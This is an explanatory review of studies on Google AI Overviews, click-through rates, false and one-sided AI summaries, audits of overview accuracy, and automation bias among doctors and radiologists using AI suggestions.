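Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, avoided both problems by controlling what people saw. In January 2026, they recruited Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants had to use Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser. They installed an extension that recorded their searches, the results pages and their clicks. It also checked their previous 20 days of browsing, so the researchers could exclude people who used their computers mainly for paid surveys.

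The extension then randomly assigned the remaining 1,065 people to three groups for two weeks. The control group of 396 used Google as normal. For another 374, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up. It sent the last 295 to AI Mode, Google's conversational search, whenever they searched.

More than 95% of participants in the first two groups said afterwards that they had noticed no change or weren't sure. Radsch (2026) reports in *No Cure Without Evidence?* that, according to Sen, only one participant guessed that the study was about AI Overviews.

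Google triggered an overview on about 42% of searches. The table separates these from the rest. In the second group, a search counts as "triggered" if it would have produced an overview without the extension.

| | Overviews shown | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to other websites per triggered search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Triggered searches with no such click | 72% | 54% |
| Clicks to other websites per untriggered search | 0.63 | 0.66 |
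| Untriggered searches with no such click | 50% | 47% |

On searches that triggered an overview, seeing it reduced clicks by 38% and made zero-click searches a third more common. On other searches, where the extension changed nothing, the differences between the groups were small and could easily be chance, as we would expect if the overviews caused the drop rather than some difference between the people in each group. After the two weeks, the researchers swapped the groups. Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren’t Lower Quality* reports that clicks fell among people who now saw overviews and rose among those who no longer did.

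In *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience*, Agarwal (2026) estimates a 39.8% fall in clicks and a 34.5% rise in zero-click searches. The paper's June revision changed the estimates very little.

The control group also provides a rough test of Pew's method. Comparing its searches that triggered an overview with those that didn't, as Pew did, gives a gap of 0.25 clicks (0.63 − 0.38). The experimental effect was 0.24 before rounding. In this sample, the kind of search that triggers an overview accounts for very little of the gap, which makes Pew's comparison look more reliable than its design alone would justify.

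Other causal evidence is less direct. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites an estimate that exposure to overviews reduced traffic to English Wikipedia articles by about 15%. Agarwal and Sen point out that this estimate compares English articles with their counterparts in other languages, so something else that affected only English readers at the time could distort it.

Pew's sample is still more representative. Agarwal and Sen's participants were desktop users willing to install tracking software for money, and the results may differ on phones, where an overview can fill the screen.

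### Which clicks disappeared

Almost all of the lost clicks came from searches with the overview at the top of the page, where it appeared more than 80% of the time. On those searches, hiding it raised clicks from 0.32 to 0.60 per search. When the overview was lower down, people clicked about 0.68 times per search whether or not it was hidden. But Google chose the positions, and it may put an overview lower on searches where people want to visit a website anyway, so moving overviews down might not restore the clicks.

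The first ordinary result lost the most clicks, getting 0.12 per search below an overview at the top of the page and 0.23 when the extension hid the overview. The Cornell students often chose the first result even when a better one was directly beneath it, so some of the lost visits probably weren't careful choices. People who used to open the first link without much thought may now read the overview in the same way.

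The revised paper also sorts searches by purpose. Informational searches made up 71% of the total, and removing the overview from them added 0.26 clicks per search, according to PPC Land. Searches for a particular website or for something to buy showed no clear change, though there were fewer of them.

When overviews were visible, participants who had said they were comfortable using AI tools clicked 0.14 fewer times per triggered search than the others. With overviews hidden, the gap was only 0.01, so the comfortable users were not simply people who rarely click. They may have relied on the summaries too readily, or been better at getting what they needed from them. Participants who trusted AI information showed a similar pattern, but it was too weak to rule out chance.

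In the survey at the end, both groups rated their satisfaction with Google, the quality of its information and the ease of finding it at about 4 out of 5. Agarwal and Sen conclude that overviews divert visits from publishers without measurably improving search. But Agarwal acknowledged in an interview with Seufert, *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, that people might not remember a slight gain in convenience after two weeks. The survey also asked how good the information seemed, but didn't check whether people ended up with the right answer.

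### Sending people to AI Mode

The third group, who used AI Mode, might offer the comparison between embedded and chat answers that laboratory studies lack. Across all searches, they averaged 0.36 clicks to other websites per search, compared with 0.52 in the control group and 0.64 among people whose overviews were hidden. They didn't click through to another website in 70% of searches, compared with 60% in the control group.

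Many people left this group, however. Some uninstalled the extension, and others installed a second one that forced Google back to plain web results. Those who remained were probably the most tolerant of AI answers, yet even they rated their satisfaction at only 2.9 out of 5. Because we can't treat them as comparable to the control group, Agarwal and Sen call the results exploratory.

Another problem with reading the lower click rate as a sign that people check less in a conversation is that AI Mode gives an AI answer to every search, while an overview appears on fewer than half. The control group's searches with an overview averaged 0.38 clicks, and 72% had no click, almost identical to AI Mode's 0.36 and 70%. The comparison is imperfect because the two sets of searches differ and the researchers counted a whole AI Mode conversation as one search. But it suggests that AI Mode may reduce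 clicks mainly by answering more searches, not by making people click less after each answer.

Stephanie Wang and colleagues ran a second randomized experiment, with 1,100 people, which Lazuk (2026) describes in *Examining New Research, "AI in Search Reduces Publisher Referrals"*. Removing Google's AI features raised the share of searches that led to an outside website by 8.8 percentage points, close to the ten points in Agarwal and Sen's data when all searches are pooled. Giving people only AI Mode lowered the share by 18.8 points, a larger drop than Agarwal and Sen found.

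Wang's participants also trusted information on Google less after using AI Mode, yet they opened fewer websites. If people clicked mainly because they had doubts, they should have opened more. Participants complained that they saw fewer sources and had trouble reaching particular sites, so they may have had doubts but no easy way to act on them. Their use of rival search engines rose by 11.2 points. Some may have switched to check an answer, and others to get a list of links.

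Neither experiment provides much evidence about how people normally use chat, because the participants typed into a search box and got a conversation they hadn't chosen, even when they only wanted to reach a particular site.

### Google's defense

Google argues that the lost clicks were not worth much. Its head of search, Liz Reid, wrote in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* (2025) that total clicks to websites had been "relatively stable" over the previous year. She added that Google was sending slightly more "quality clicks," after which users don't quickly go back. She argued that people who ask when the next full moon is may be satisfied with the answer on the page, while those with deeper questions still click through. In April 2026, she said that AI mostly cuts "bounce" clicks, in which people open a page, take a quick fact and leave (Search Engine Land,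 *Google’s Liz Reid on AI search changes, query shifts, and AI slop*).

The claim about total clicks is consistent with the experiment. Total clicks equal the number of searches times the average clicks per search, so they can hold steady even if clicks per search fall, as long as people search more. Reid says AI Overviews have led people to search more. Agarwal and Sen found no significant effect on the number of searches, but their estimate is imprecise. The control group averaged 98 searches in two weeks, and the group without overviews averaged 5 fewer, with a margin of error of about 17 either way. Two weeks is also a short time for people to start asking new kinds of questions.

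The revised paper also tests the claim about bounce clicks, which is easier to check. Hiding the overviews did not make the average visit look worse. If overviews mainly removed worthless visits, hiding them should have brought those visits back and lowered the average. Search Engine Journal reports that in both groups about four in ten same-tab clicks led back to the results page, and roughly 18% of visits ended within ten seconds with no further activity. Time on the websites did not differ significantly either.

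The extra clicks made up about 38% of all clicks in the group with hidden overviews. If they had all been bounces, that group's bounce rate would have been around 49% (0.62 × 18 + 0.38 × 100). So the strong version of Google's claim is wrong, at least for these users. A milder version might still be true, because if the extra clicks bounced 28% of the time, the group's overall rate would rise only to about 22%, and a four-point difference is much harder to detect.

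Sen told Seufert that the two sides may disagree because Google is measuring something the extension couldn't observe, such as purchases. Google has not released the data behind its claim.

### Do fewer clicks mean less scrutiny?

A click can be verification only if the reader already has an answer to check. When the extension hid the overview, many people who opened a page were looking for their first answer, which the overview would otherwise have given them before they clicked. The entire drop in clicks could therefore come from people who no longer needed to open a page for a first answer, with no drop in checking.

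It would be fairer to compare how often people consulted two sources. With overviews hidden, 46% of triggered searches led to at least one outside click, and the published average was 0.61 clicks per search. Subtracting first clicks leaves 0.15 later clicks per search, so people opened two or more pages in at most 15% of these searches. With overviews shown, 28% of searches led to at least one outside click, and anyone who had read the overview before clicking had then seen two sources.

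On this measure, overviews might even have increased comparison. But 28% is an upper limit, because some people surely scrolled past the overview to the link they wanted, and others clicked for more detail without doubting the overview, so the figures are also consistent with much less comparison than before.

Readers can also compare sources without clicking. Each ordinary result comes with a line or two of text, and a patient who reads "every two weeks" in the overview might see "weekly" in a hospital's snippet just below. Researchers would record that search as zero-click, even though the patient had checked the overview against another source, possibly usefully. Scrolling data would give some indication of how often people look that far. *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026), the registered plan for the experiment, listed scrolling and time on the results page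 among the main outcomes, but the April draft left the detailed scrolling analysis for a later version.

People also don't always lose something when they skip a check. Search specialists call it "good abandonment" when someone gets what they need from the results page and stops there. Even without overviews, 54% of the searches studied ended with no visit to another website, so the habit of stopping at the results page is older than the AI text.

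Google's standard for a good click is also a poor measure of whether people are checking. Suppose the patient opens the hospital's page, finds the sentence about blood tests and leaves after eight seconds. The experiment would count that visit as a bounce, and Google would regard it as low in quality, even though it was an efficient way to check. If she goes back to the results, she may have found the page useless, or she may want a second opinion. The equal bounce rates therefore weaken Google's argument about the value of visits to publishers, but they don't show whether people made those visits to check anything.

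Clicks on the sources an overview cites are a clearer sign of checking, and they are rare. Radsch puts them at about 7% of outbound clicks on searches with an overview, or between two and three for every hundred such searches (0.07 × 0.37 ≈ 0.026). Pew's figure was one in a hundred. In the study of references described earlier, ChatGPT users clicked a reference about 12% of the time, so people may follow citations less on a search page than in a chat. But doubtful readers may prefer the ordinary links below the summary on a search page. Chapekis and colleagues also note that on a phone, the overview may not display any sources until the user expands it.

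The better reason to worry about lost clicks is that people who open a page can come across a correction they weren't looking for. A web page shows who wrote it and when, and it usually has room for exceptions, whereas the typical overview in Pew's data was 67 words long. A patient who opens a hospital's page just to find out how often to have her blood tested may also read that the medicine can become toxic within days, which gives her reason to doubt the two-week answer. If she is satisfied with the overview, she never sees the warning, even though she is no less careful than before.

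Agarwal and Sen's extension recorded clicks, scrolling and searches, but their analysis didn't assess whether the summaries were accurate, so it doesn't distinguish readers who skipped an unnecessary check from those who accepted a mistake.

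## What happens when the summary on a search page is wrong or one-sided?

Bink and colleagues deliberately put false summaries on search pages for health questions to test whether people would accept them. People who saw a false summary gave far fewer correct answers than people with ordinary results, but were just as confident. One-sided summaries also change opinions, though only modestly. How much this matters in everyday searching depends on how often real summaries fail. Estimates vary widely, partly because some audits check whether a summary is true and others check whether its sources support it.

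### A false health overview

Bink and colleagues recruited 261 people through Prolific and gave each person one of three questions from the study by Mayerhofer and colleagues: whether antioxidants help female subfertility, whether melatonin helps with jet lag, or whether traction helps low back pain. Of these treatments, only melatonin works. Participants could type any query and open any result. They then answered yes or no and rated their confidence.

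The researchers randomly assigned participants to three versions of the search page. The first had only ordinary results. The second added an AI overview at the top, which Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote from the search result snippets. Hidden instructions made the model give the wrong answer whenever someone tried to get a direct answer to the assigned medical question. The third had the same overview and a coaching chatbot, which taught people how to judge sources but declined to answer the medical question.

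| | Plain results | False overview | False overview and coach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 88 | 81 | 92 |
| Correct answers | 65.9% | 43.2% | 52.2% |
| Average confidence (1 to 7) | 5.33 | 5.27 | 5.08 |
| Opened at least one result | 85.2% | 64.2% | 42.4% |

The false overview lowered accuracy by 22.7 percentage points. Reading the false answer may lower accuracy by more, because this average includes participants who never searched for a direct answer and so would not have seen it. The small differences in confidence could easily be due to chance, so participants apparently didn't sense that anything was wrong.

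The false overview probably reduced accuracy less on the melatonin question than on the other two. Across all three groups, 89.4% of people got the melatonin question right, compared with 41.7% for antioxidants and 32.6% for traction. The paper's statistical model implies that the false overview reduced accuracy from about 95% to 83% for melatonin, from 57% to 26% for antioxidants and from 47% to 19% for traction. These figures are rough because the model assumes that the overview changed the odds of a correct answer by the same factor for every question.

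One possible reason is that the false overview matched the search results below it better for some questions than for others. Snippets that only answered "yes" were about twice as common as snippets that only answered "no." The false overview also gave "yes" as the answer for antioxidants and traction, so it agreed with much of what was below it, but it gave "no" for melatonin. Readers may therefore reject a false summary mainly when the results below contradict it. But three questions are too few to establish this, and many people may have already believed that melatonin works.

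### How much of the harm came from fewer clicks?

Participants who opened at least one search result were right 62.0% of the time, compared with 40.0% for those who opened none. Bink and colleagues made this comparison after seeing the main results. Participants also chose whether to open anything, so those who did may already have been more careful.

A small part of the gap between people who opened a result and those who didn't arises because people with plain results opened the most pages and had no false overview to mislead them. If opening a result had made no difference within any group, those who opened one would still have scored about 56% and the others about 51%. The rest of the gap reflects some mix of the benefit of reading pages and differences between the people who did and didn't read them.

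The drop in clicks explains little of the harm. The false overview reduced the share of people who opened any result by 21 points. Even if opening a result caused the whole 22-point gap in accuracy, that reduction would lower accuracy by only 0.21 × 22 ≈ 4.6 points, or about a fifth of the actual fall. Most of the fall presumably came from the false text itself, including its effect on people who did open a result.

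The paper's planned test found no significant difference in the number of pages people visited, which seems to contradict the table. But the averages the paper reports (2.00, 1.88 and 1.62 pages) match the total of 311 clicks only if they exclude people who opened no pages. Across all participants, the averages were about 1.7 pages with plain results, 1.2 with the false overview and 0.7 with the coach.

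The pages people chose also limited what they could learn from checking. After each query, 56.0% of first clicks went to results whose snippet answered only "yes," and 1.8% to results whose snippet answered only "no." Someone who doubted the false overview on traction would therefore probably have opened a page that seemed to agree with it.

### A chatbot that coaches instead of answering

The group with the coaching chatbot scored 52.2%, between the other two groups. Its difference from the plain-results group had a p-value of 0.043, which the researchers did not count as significant because they had set a stricter threshold of 0.0125 to account for testing four hypotheses. They suggest that the coaching may have helped people resist the false overview, but the evidence is weak. The lack of a significant difference doesn't show that coached people did as well as those with plain results,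 and the coached group's nine-point lead over people who saw the overview alone could easily be chance.

Of the 92 people who had the coach, 89 sent it at least one message, and their conversations lasted about three minutes on average. Most of them talked to the coach before searching, and they then opened fewer results than either of the other groups. Discussing how to check information seems to have taken up some of the time they would otherwise have spent checking it.

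Many participants wanted an answer and found the coach's questions tedious. One objected, "if i knew that i wouldnt need you." Others said the coach made them think before searching, which could help them later, but the experiment lasted only one short session.

### What a correct overview might do

None of the groups saw a correct overview, so the experiment measures the harm from a false overview but not the benefit of a correct one. On the two hard questions, about half of the people with plain results would have been wrong according to the model, so a correct overview might have helped many of them. It might also have reduced clicks just as much, in which case people would have been better informed despite checking less.

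The experiment also had no chatbot that answered the medical questions, so it can't show whether people accept a false answer more readily on a search page than in a chat.

*Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026) describes an experiment with both accurate and false AI help, though the AI answered questions about videos rather than summarizing search results. The accurate assistant improved people's accuracy, mainly by saving them from watching long videos. For one group, the researchers replaced it in the last round with an assistant that gave wrong answers, without telling participants. Accuracy then fell to around 20% when people hadn't watched the relevant part of the video, but was only about 5% to 9% below the control group's when they had. People chose whether to watch, just as they choose whether to open search results, so some of the difference may be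 because more careful participants were more likely to watch.

### A summary that takes one side

A summary that reports only one side of a debate can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,004 American adults. Each person looked at a mock results page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page listed 12 results in random order, with four describing benefits, four describing harms and four neutral.

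A control group saw only these results. The other groups also saw an AI summary of about 100 words that presented either the benefits or the harms, placed at the top or in the middle of the page. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the summaries using only the headlines and snippets on the page, so they added emphasis but no new information.

Participants then rated the product or practice on six-point scales, such as harmful to beneficial. Summaries of benefits raised ratings by 0.38 points, and summaries of harms lowered them by 0.40. Both shifts are about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is small for one person but could matter across millions of searches.

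The summaries had less effect on what people planned to do and which policies they supported. Summaries of harms shifted both by a little over a fifth of a standard deviation, while the effects of summaries of benefits were small enough to be due to chance. The difference between the two kinds of summary was not statistically significant, so these results don't establish that harms persuade more than benefits.

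A summary's position mattered less than its presence. Moving a summary of harms from the middle of the page to the top shifted attitudes by a further 0.17 standard deviations. For summaries of benefits, the extra shift was 0.10 and could have been chance. Position had no clear effect on intentions or policy support. Combining the paper's estimates suggests that a summary of harms lowered ratings by about 0.5 points at the top and 0.3 in the middle. Putting summaries lower on the page would therefore weaken their influence but not remove it.

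The effects of position and repetition are hard to separate here. People saw the favored arguments twice, once in the summary and once in the results, but the opposing arguments only once. Draws and colleagues' ranking experiment suggested that people move towards whichever view is more common in what they read, which may also explain these results. Participants with a summary spent about as long on the page as the control group, although they had more text to read, so they may have read the results below the summary less closely.

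Participants saw static images of a search they hadn't chosen to make. They couldn't click anything, and the web addresses were fictitious, so anyone who suspected that a summary was one-sided could check it only against the results on the page. The experiment also had no summary written by a person. Xu and colleagues therefore show that a slanted summary can persuade, but not that an AI summary persuades more than the same words in any other box of text.

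Checking individual claims doesn't protect readers much against this kind of slant, because every claim may match its source.

### "Unsupported" and "false" are different

Audits of real AI Overviews often report how many claims their cited pages support. A claim can lack support and still be true, or have support and be false if the cited page is wrong. The distinction matters because it determines what a reader learns by opening the source:

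| | The cited page supports the claim | The cited page doesn't support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The claim is true | She confirms it | She can't confirm it and may reject it |
| The claim is false | She is wrongly reassured | She has a chance to notice the mistake |

If the patient with the new medicine reads in the overview that she needs a blood test every two weeks, and the overview cites an outdated page with the same advice, checking that page carefully will make her more confident in the wrong answer.

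The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes two kinds of error in overviews. According to one overview, there was no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, although Google had found the right website and it listed him as a member. Anyone who opened that page could have seen the mistake. Another overview gave the wrong opening year for the Bob Marley Museum, based on a Facebook post, a travel blog and a Wikipedia page that conflicted with one another. A reader who opened only one of these sources might have found the wrong year confirmed.

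### How often cited pages support the overviews

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* reports an audit of 55,393 trending American searches from March and April 2026, which produced 7,583 overviews. The researchers used an AI model to divide the overviews into separate claims and compare 98,020 claims with the text of all the pages each overview cited. The model classified 11.0% of the claims as unsupported. No cited page mentioned 7.0% of the claims, a cited page contradicted another 2.7%, and the cited pages disagreed with each other about 1.4%. One contradicted claim was that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon. According to the sources, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

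The overviews contained about 13 claims each, and only 41.9% of overviews had support for every claim. If each claim independently had an 11% chance of being unsupported, only about 22% of overviews would be fully supported (0.89¹³ ≈ 0.22), so the unsupported claims must be concentrated in some overviews.

Part of the 11.0% unsupported share comes from the method. The researchers could not read cited pages on Facebook, YouTube and similar sites. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts had also often changed by the time the researchers downloaded the cited pages. Health overviews did better than average, with support for 94.8% of their claims, but there were only 74 such overviews. About half of the searches were about sports.

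Agnoli and colleagues found much weaker support in their September 2026 audit of health overviews. They estimate that cited pages supported 56.7% of the statements with a citation, plus or minus about 12 percentage points. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. In one example, a parent asked about a child who had bumped their head, and the overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

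This doesn't mean Google's overviews got worse between spring and autumn. The health questions were longer and more complex than typical searches. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* also counted a claim as supported if any page cited in the overview backed it, even loosely. Agnoli and colleagues checked each statement against the pages cited for it, using a classifier that was stricter than human coders. They corrected for that strictness, which is one reason their margin of error is so wide.

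The classifier came from Oumi, a company that sells tools for building and evaluating AI models. Oumi also ran its own analysis at the request of the New York Times. Webb (2026), in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, reports that cited sources supported 67% of the claims in 1,609 overviews from early 2026. Oumi checked each claim against the specific passages Google linked to, so a claim supported elsewhere on the same page could count as unsupported. Oumi has a commercial interest in showing that AI answers need checking, and Webb's article promotes its products throughout, including the evaluation model used to produce these results.

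### How often the overviews are wrong

Oumi's analysis also measured accuracy, using SimpleQA, a set of factual questions with known answers. According to The Decoder, 85% of overviews answered correctly in October 2025 and 91% did in February 2026, after Google upgraded from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. Google objected that SimpleQA contains mistakes and doesn't resemble what people search for. SimpleQA's questions are also unusually hard, because OpenAI kept only those that at least one AI model had failed, so the error rate on everyday factual searches may well be lower than 9%.

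Overviews can become more accurate while fewer of them are fully supported. On 158 questions for which Oumi could compare both models, the share of overviews that were correct rose from 89% to 94%, but the share that were both correct and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%. Webb calls an overview "trustworthy" only if it is both correct and fully supported, and 39% of the larger sample met that standard. The 50% in his title consists mostly of correct answers with at least one unsupported claim, so it is not the share of overviews that were wrong.

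Agnoli and colleagues found almost no relationship between how well an overview's sources supported it and how accurate it was. Overviews without citations scored about as well on accuracy and completeness as overviews with them. The team suggests that Gemini may write partly from what it learned in training, or may add citations after composing the answer, but the data can't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, a low support rate is weak evidence of how many health overviews are false.

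Estimates of how often overviews are wrong also depend on how closely someone checks. Of the health overviews, 93.4% passed a general check for factual errors, but 28% of those that passed still contained a specific wrong or harmful claim that physicians had warned about in advance. The 28% figure seems a better guide to the danger than the pass rate, because physicians had named the errors that would matter for each question. The overviews did better on emergencies, recommending care with suitable urgency in 94.9% of the cases that called for it.

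*Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), an earlier audit, covered 1,508 searches about baby care and pregnancy run in April 2025. Google showed both an AI Overview and a featured snippet for 322 of them, and human coders judged the two inconsistent in about a third of those cases.

Few of these inconsistencies were direct contradictions. In 1.8% of pairs, one answer amounted to yes and the other to no. Another 18.7% gave different numbers, and 11.8% differed in other ways, such as the severity of a risk or the age at which advice applied. Hu and colleagues didn't determine which answer was right, and two different answers can both be reasonable, as when sources give different ranges for how long baby acne lasts. Only 11% of overviews included advice to consult a medical professional, though the researchers acknowledge that there is no agreed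 standard for which searches need it.

Google also seems to hold back some poor overviews. Hu and colleagues found 157 that Google had generated but hidden from users. Of these, 16% had little relevance to the search, compared with about 1% of the visible ones. The hidden overviews also agreed with the featured snippet much less often.

The main figures from the four audits measure different things:

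| Audit | Searches | Source support | Accuracy or consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Baby care and pregnancy, April 2025 | Not measured | 32% of pairs inconsistent with the featured snippet |
| Webb | Difficult factual questions, early 2026 | 67% of claims | 91% of overviews correct |
| *Measuring Google AI Overviews* | Trending searches, spring 2026 | 89% of claims | Not measured |
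| Agnoli and colleagues | Health questions, September 2026 | About 57% of cited statements | 22% contained a harmful or wrong claim that physicians had named |

### From error rates to misled readers

If 9% of overviews give the wrong answer, and each wrong one lowers accuracy by 23 points, as in the experiment by Bink and colleagues, a rough estimate of the average loss across all searches with an overview is two points (0.09 × 23 ≈ 2.1). The other 91% would offset this loss if they raised accuracy by an average of 2.3 points, which seems achievable on questions that people often get wrong with plain results.

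Searches vary widely around the average. A wrong release date for a film does almost no harm. The audits found more frequent problems in health searches, where a single mistake can outweigh many small gains. The 23-point figure may also be too low for everyday use, because participants answered only one question and didn't see the long run of correct answers that encourages people to stop checking.

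## Do people check AI suggestions inside medical, writing and coding software?

People who accept a false search summary often lack the knowledge to spot the mistake. Doctors and programmers usually know enough to judge the AI suggestions in their work software, and they are responsible for the result. Doctors in simulations still missed most of the errors researchers planted in AI-written text. In real clinics, doctors ignored or rewrote most of the drafts AI produced for them. Both findings can be true because a doctor who ignores most drafts may still read the others too quickly.

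### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Next to each image, the radiologists saw a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had actually prepared the ratings themselves, making the first ten correct and 12 of the other 40 wrong. Sánchez reports how often the radiologists chose the correct rating:

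| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Least | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Most | 82.3% | 45.5% |

A simple model gives a sense of how much the radiologists relied on the suggestions. Suppose a radiologist copies the suggestion with probability *f* and otherwise judges for herself, with probability *a* of being right. Her chance of choosing the correct rating is:

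- *f* + (1 − *f*)*a* when the suggestion is right
- (1 − *f*)*a* when the suggestion is wrong

The difference between the two is *f*. By this estimate, the least experienced radiologists copied about 60% of the suggestions and were right about 49% of the time when they judged for themselves. The most experienced copied about 37% and were right about 72% of the time when they judged for themselves.

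If those estimates are roughly correct, the least experienced group still benefited from the suggestions. 70% of the last 40 suggestions were right, so this group's overall accuracy was about 62% (0.7 × 79.7 + 0.3 × 19.8), compared with an estimated 49% without them. The most experienced group scored about 71%, almost the same as its estimated accuracy without the suggestions. As with search rankings, deferring can be reasonable for people whose own judgment is less reliable.

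The model is crude. If a radiologist wavers between two neighboring ratings and lets the suggestion decide, the model counts her as having copied it without looking at the mammogram. It also assumes that the mammograms with wrong suggestions were no harder to rate than the others. Dratsch and colleagues had no group that read the mammograms unaided, so they did not measure the radiologists' own accuracy directly.

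A smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, did compare readings with and without AI. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, in 20 brain scans. In some scans, the AI marked harmless features as possible aneurysms. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of those scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 23.3% when they saw the false marks. For moderately experienced readers, the figure fell from 60.0% to 46.7%. For very experienced readers, it was 63.3% both times.

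In both experiments, experience helped people resist wrong suggestions. It seems to have protected the brain-scan readers completely and the radiologists only partly. But each experience group in the brain-scan study contributed just 30 readings of these scans with AI and 30 without. Knowing about AI may protect people less than knowing the subject. Sánchez describes a trial in which wrong advice from a language model misled physicians even though they had been trained in AI literacy.

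Hospitals may still get better results overall when they use AI. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, also described by Sánchez, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard procedure of two readings. Their reading workload fell by 44%. The trial measured how well radiologists and a real AI system performed together, which is what someone deciding whether to buy such a system needs to know. Designing safeguards for it requires knowing what happens when the AI is wrong, which Dratsch and colleagues measured.

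### Planted errors in a doctor's inbox

Patients increasingly write to their doctors through online portals. To help with the workload, some medical record systems now draft a reply with AI and show it beside the patient's message. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that more than 100 health systems use generative AI in clinicians' inboxes.

Suppose the patient with the new medicine asks her doctor how often to have her blood tested, and the draft reply wrongly says every two weeks. The doctor knows the medicine and can open the patient's record, so she can catch the mistake without an outside source if she pays enough attention.

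Biro and colleagues tested how carefully doctors check AI-drafted messages in a simulation published in 2025, *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*. They asked 20 practicing primary care doctors to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies, four of which contained serious errors. One misspelled a medicine's name, another gave outdated advice on Covid vaccines, a third missed signs of a possible blood clot, and the fourth treated a child's diabetic emergency as a stomach bug.

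In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors missed, on average, two thirds of the four faulty AI drafts. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and only one corrected all four. In the survey afterwards, 90% of the doctors considered the AI's performance trustworthy, and 75% considered the drafts safe to use.

Medical Economics also reports that between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least 20% must have edited the draft but left the error in. Counting edits therefore overstates how well people check, because a doctor can add a kind opening line to a reply about a child's stomach bug without considering whether the diagnosis is right.

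The error in the child's case was an omission, like the missing content Agnoli and colleagues found in AI Overviews. The draft gave ordinary advice about stomach viruses, which would have been fine for a different child. Only five of the 20 doctors caught the problem, which required diagnosing the child from the patient's message instead of looking for something odd in the reply.

Biro and colleagues suggest that the 14 sound drafts may have made the doctors less vigilant. But four bad drafts in 18 is a high rate, and a doctor who noticed the first one had good reason to read the rest carefully. The doctors may also have taken less care because no real patient was waiting for the reply. The simulation had no comparison group of doctors who wrote their own replies, so we don't know how many would have missed the blood clot or the diabetic emergency anyway. The outdated vaccine advice is easier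 to attribute to the AI, although some doctors might have given it themselves.

### Drafts that doctors ignore

Doctors in real clinics have used the drafts far less often than the survey answers suggest. Garcia, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, followed 162 clinicians at Stanford for five weeks. The software showed each draft with two buttons, one to start with the draft and one to start a blank reply. On average, clinicians chose the draft for 20% of the replies that had one. The rate was 15% for physicians and similar staff in primary care and 44% for clinical pharmacists.

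The 20% figure gives every clinician equal weight, however many messages each one answered. If we pool the replies, clinicians chose the draft about 14% of the time (an average of 8.6 out of 59.4 replies each). Clinicians who opened a draft also didn't necessarily use its text, since they could delete it.

In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025) analyzed 919 replies by 100 clinicians at a Dutch hospital. The clinicians began with the AI draft 58% of the time, but only 43% of those replies matched the draft by more than about 10%. Clinicians therefore used more than a small part of the AI's text in about a quarter of all replies (227 of 919).

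When the Dutch clinicians did use the draft text, their typical reply contained 86% of its words. This resembles the split among chat users, except that it is between replies rather than people. The clinicians seem to have decided fairly quickly whether a draft was any good, then either rewritten it or lightly edited it. Light editing is sensible if that first decision is sound, but a clinician who judges a draft by its tone or opening sentence may keep a clinical mistake further down.

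Other hospitals saw similar results. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025) describe two live pilots in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI*. Clinicians used 12% of the drafts in one pilot. In the other, they initially used 17.5%, and used only 2.6% with little or no editing. If both of the second pilot's percentages refer to all the drafts, about one in seven of those used went out nearly unchanged. In the simulation by Biro and colleagues, over a third of doctors sent each faulty draft completely unchanged. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) also conclude in *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* that adoption in live pilots was low and that clinicians almost always had to edit the drafts.

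### Reading for longer

The time doctors spend on an AI-drafted reply may also show how closely they check it. Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, compared 52 volunteers with 70 colleagues who had no drafts. The study randomly assigned the volunteers to get drafts either immediately or three weeks later. The drafts increased the time doctors spent reading before they began a reply by 21.8% and the length of replies by 17.9%, but had no clear effect on the time spent replying.

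The doctors may have read for longer only because they had more text in front of them, and the increase was small. In the group that got the drafts at once, the median reading time rose from 26 to 31 seconds. One draft printed in the paper was 103 words long and would take about 26 seconds to read at an ordinary 240 words a minute, so five extra seconds would not be enough to read it. But many messages had no draft, and doctors could keep reading after they clicked to reply, so the small increase doesn't prove that they skimmed.

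In the Dutch study, doctors took a median of 34 seconds to start a reply when they chose a blank page and 53 seconds when they kept a substantial part of the draft. The drafts were only about 50 words long, so the extra 19 seconds was enough to read one and think about it briefly. This comparison has a different weakness, since doctors chose when to use the drafts and may have used them for more complicated messages.

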